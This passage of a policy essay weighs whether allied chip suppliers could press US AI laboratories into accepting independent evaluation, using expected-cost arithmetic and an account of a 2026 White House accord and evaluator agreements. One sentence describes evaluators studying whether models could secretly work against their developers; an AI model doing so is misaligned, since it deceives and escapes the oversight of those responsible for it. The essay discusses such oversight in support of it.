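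Washington could also punish all five severely at once. None of their threats would then be credible, but American importers and consumers would suffer much more. How much a coalition reduces R therefore depends on how much harm to Americans Washington will accept.

A coalition may fall apart even if it benefits every member. A member that stays gets V − S − R, or 10 − 5 − 4 = $1 billion. If it leaves while the other four stay, it still gets most of the slowdown's benefit, perhaps $8 billion, and loses only the $5 billion cost of backing down, for a net gain of $3 billion. Each member therefore does better by leaving, although each would lose $5 billion if all five left. A penalty of more than $2 billion for leaving would make staying the better choice. If the departing member could also earn $3 billion by taking its partners' customers, as Samsung might, the penalty would have to exceed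 $5 billion.

The choice of demand matters just as much. Suppose losing most new accelerators for a year would cost the United States $100 billion, outside evaluation of its models would cost $5 billion, and a halt to training more capable models would cost $500 billion. Most of the cost of evaluation would be the political embarrassment of accepting foreign terms, and much of the cost of a halt would be the loss of the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

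Washington might put the chance that a single ally would carry out its threat at 2%. That makes the expected loss $2 billion, too little to win even outside evaluation. Now suppose Taiwan and South Korea both threaten to act, and Washington thinks each has a 20% chance of following through. Either could stop most new accelerators, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

The expected loss rises to $36 billion, which is more than enough to make a developer accept outside evaluation but far too little to make it accept a halt. A developer would refuse a halt even if denial were certain, because denial would cost it $100 billion and halting would cost it $500 billion. The 36% chance of denial is probably too high, because the two decisions are not independent and Taipei would be more likely to give way if Seoul did.

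A demand to halt becomes more realistic if China would halt too, because the United States would no longer be giving up its lead and C might fall to $60 billion. The coalition would still have to convince Washington that denial was more than 60% likely. Allies therefore have a reason to help arrange a Chinese commitment before threatening anything, which brings their position close to MIRI's.

### What the laboratories agreed to in September 2026

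The modest demand may seem unnecessary, because American laboratories accepted a version of it without pressure from suppliers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to supervise the work.

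The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The companies are to develop standards together. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella came to the White House but did not sign, so the accord does not include two of the three largest cloud companies, which a supply condition would have to pass through.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to evaluators. In October it began giving a team from the testing organisation METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

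OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them. But he argues that the access falls short of Sam Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

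The main disagreement has been over publication. Dario Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and does not seek approval over whole reports.

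Apollo's terms show how such a compromise works. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### What a supply condition would add

The companies have already accepted the principle of outside evaluation, so C for a supply condition should include only the extra cost of stricter terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, could supply the wording. Under its terms, evaluators would keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and have no other significant business with the companies. Each company would admit several organisations with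 different expertise, and evaluators could explain where they disagreed.

A condition based on these terms could make a real difference to publication rights, which the laboratories still negotiate contract by contract. A company worried that its rivals would reveal less could accept a disclosure rule that applied to all of them. The condition could also cover Microsoft and Amazon, which buy the chips but have not signed the accord. It could keep evaluators in place after a four-month pilot ended or a new chief executive lost interest.

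Checking this condition would be much easier than checking a halt. Evaluators could publish a short statement each year confirming that they had received the agreed access, and cloud companies could refuse to rent new accelerators to any laboratory without such a statement. Dutch or Korean officials would not need to enter an American data centre. But there may be too few evaluators. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. The allies could help by training more evaluators, although Washington would be suspicious of any paid by a foreign government.

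Timing is the main argument against threatening supply now. The companies began admitting evaluators within weeks of promising to, and a foreign ultimatum could make them feel obliged to resist a safeguard they had chosen. If their voluntary programmes improve, the condition would add little and still provoke retaliation. It would be most useful if a laboratory ended its programme or kept evaluators from publishing something important. The allies could agree on the terms in advance and say they would apply them only if that happened. They would risk nothing at first, and the companies would have another reason to keep their promises.

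### Why Washington might object to terms it has endorsed

Trump presented the accord as a success for voluntary restraint. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, but that would be American law. Since Trump is not yet willing to make the terms compulsory himself, he is unlikely to let the South Korean or Dutch government do so.

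Brookings expects the United States to resist even a much milder plan, in which middle powers would build some AI capacity of their own and withhold nothing. It thinks Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use defence relationships to discourage members or invoke its powers over chip imports. If that is right, Washington would react to any safety condition, though the condition's content would affect how strongly.

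The allies could make it more awkward for Washington to resist by taking their conditions from the accord's own words. South Korea might license HBM sales to any buyer whose AI customers had an independent evaluator and a board safety committee, and apply the same rule to Korean laboratories. Washington would then have to explain why American companies should not have to prove they were keeping promises they made at the White House. It would probably answer that no foreign government should decide whether an American company gets chips, and many Americans who favour outside evaluation would agree.

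Help from inside the United States would therefore matter more than another chokepoint. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that building international safety frameworks now falls to middle powers, but that they must work closely with Silicon Valley. If several laboratories publicly supported the stricter terms, Washington could not easily present those terms as an attack on American industry, and both C and R would fall. The laboratories could also ask Congress to write the terms into law, and if it did, the allies would not need to threaten to withhold chips.

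The allies could make evaluation a condition of buying AI rather than of selling chips. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. Under a joint rule that European, Japanese and Korean public bodies buy only independently evaluated models, a laboratory that refused evaluation would lose those customers. It would lose much less than it would in a chip shortage, but TSMC and SK hynix would keep all their sales.
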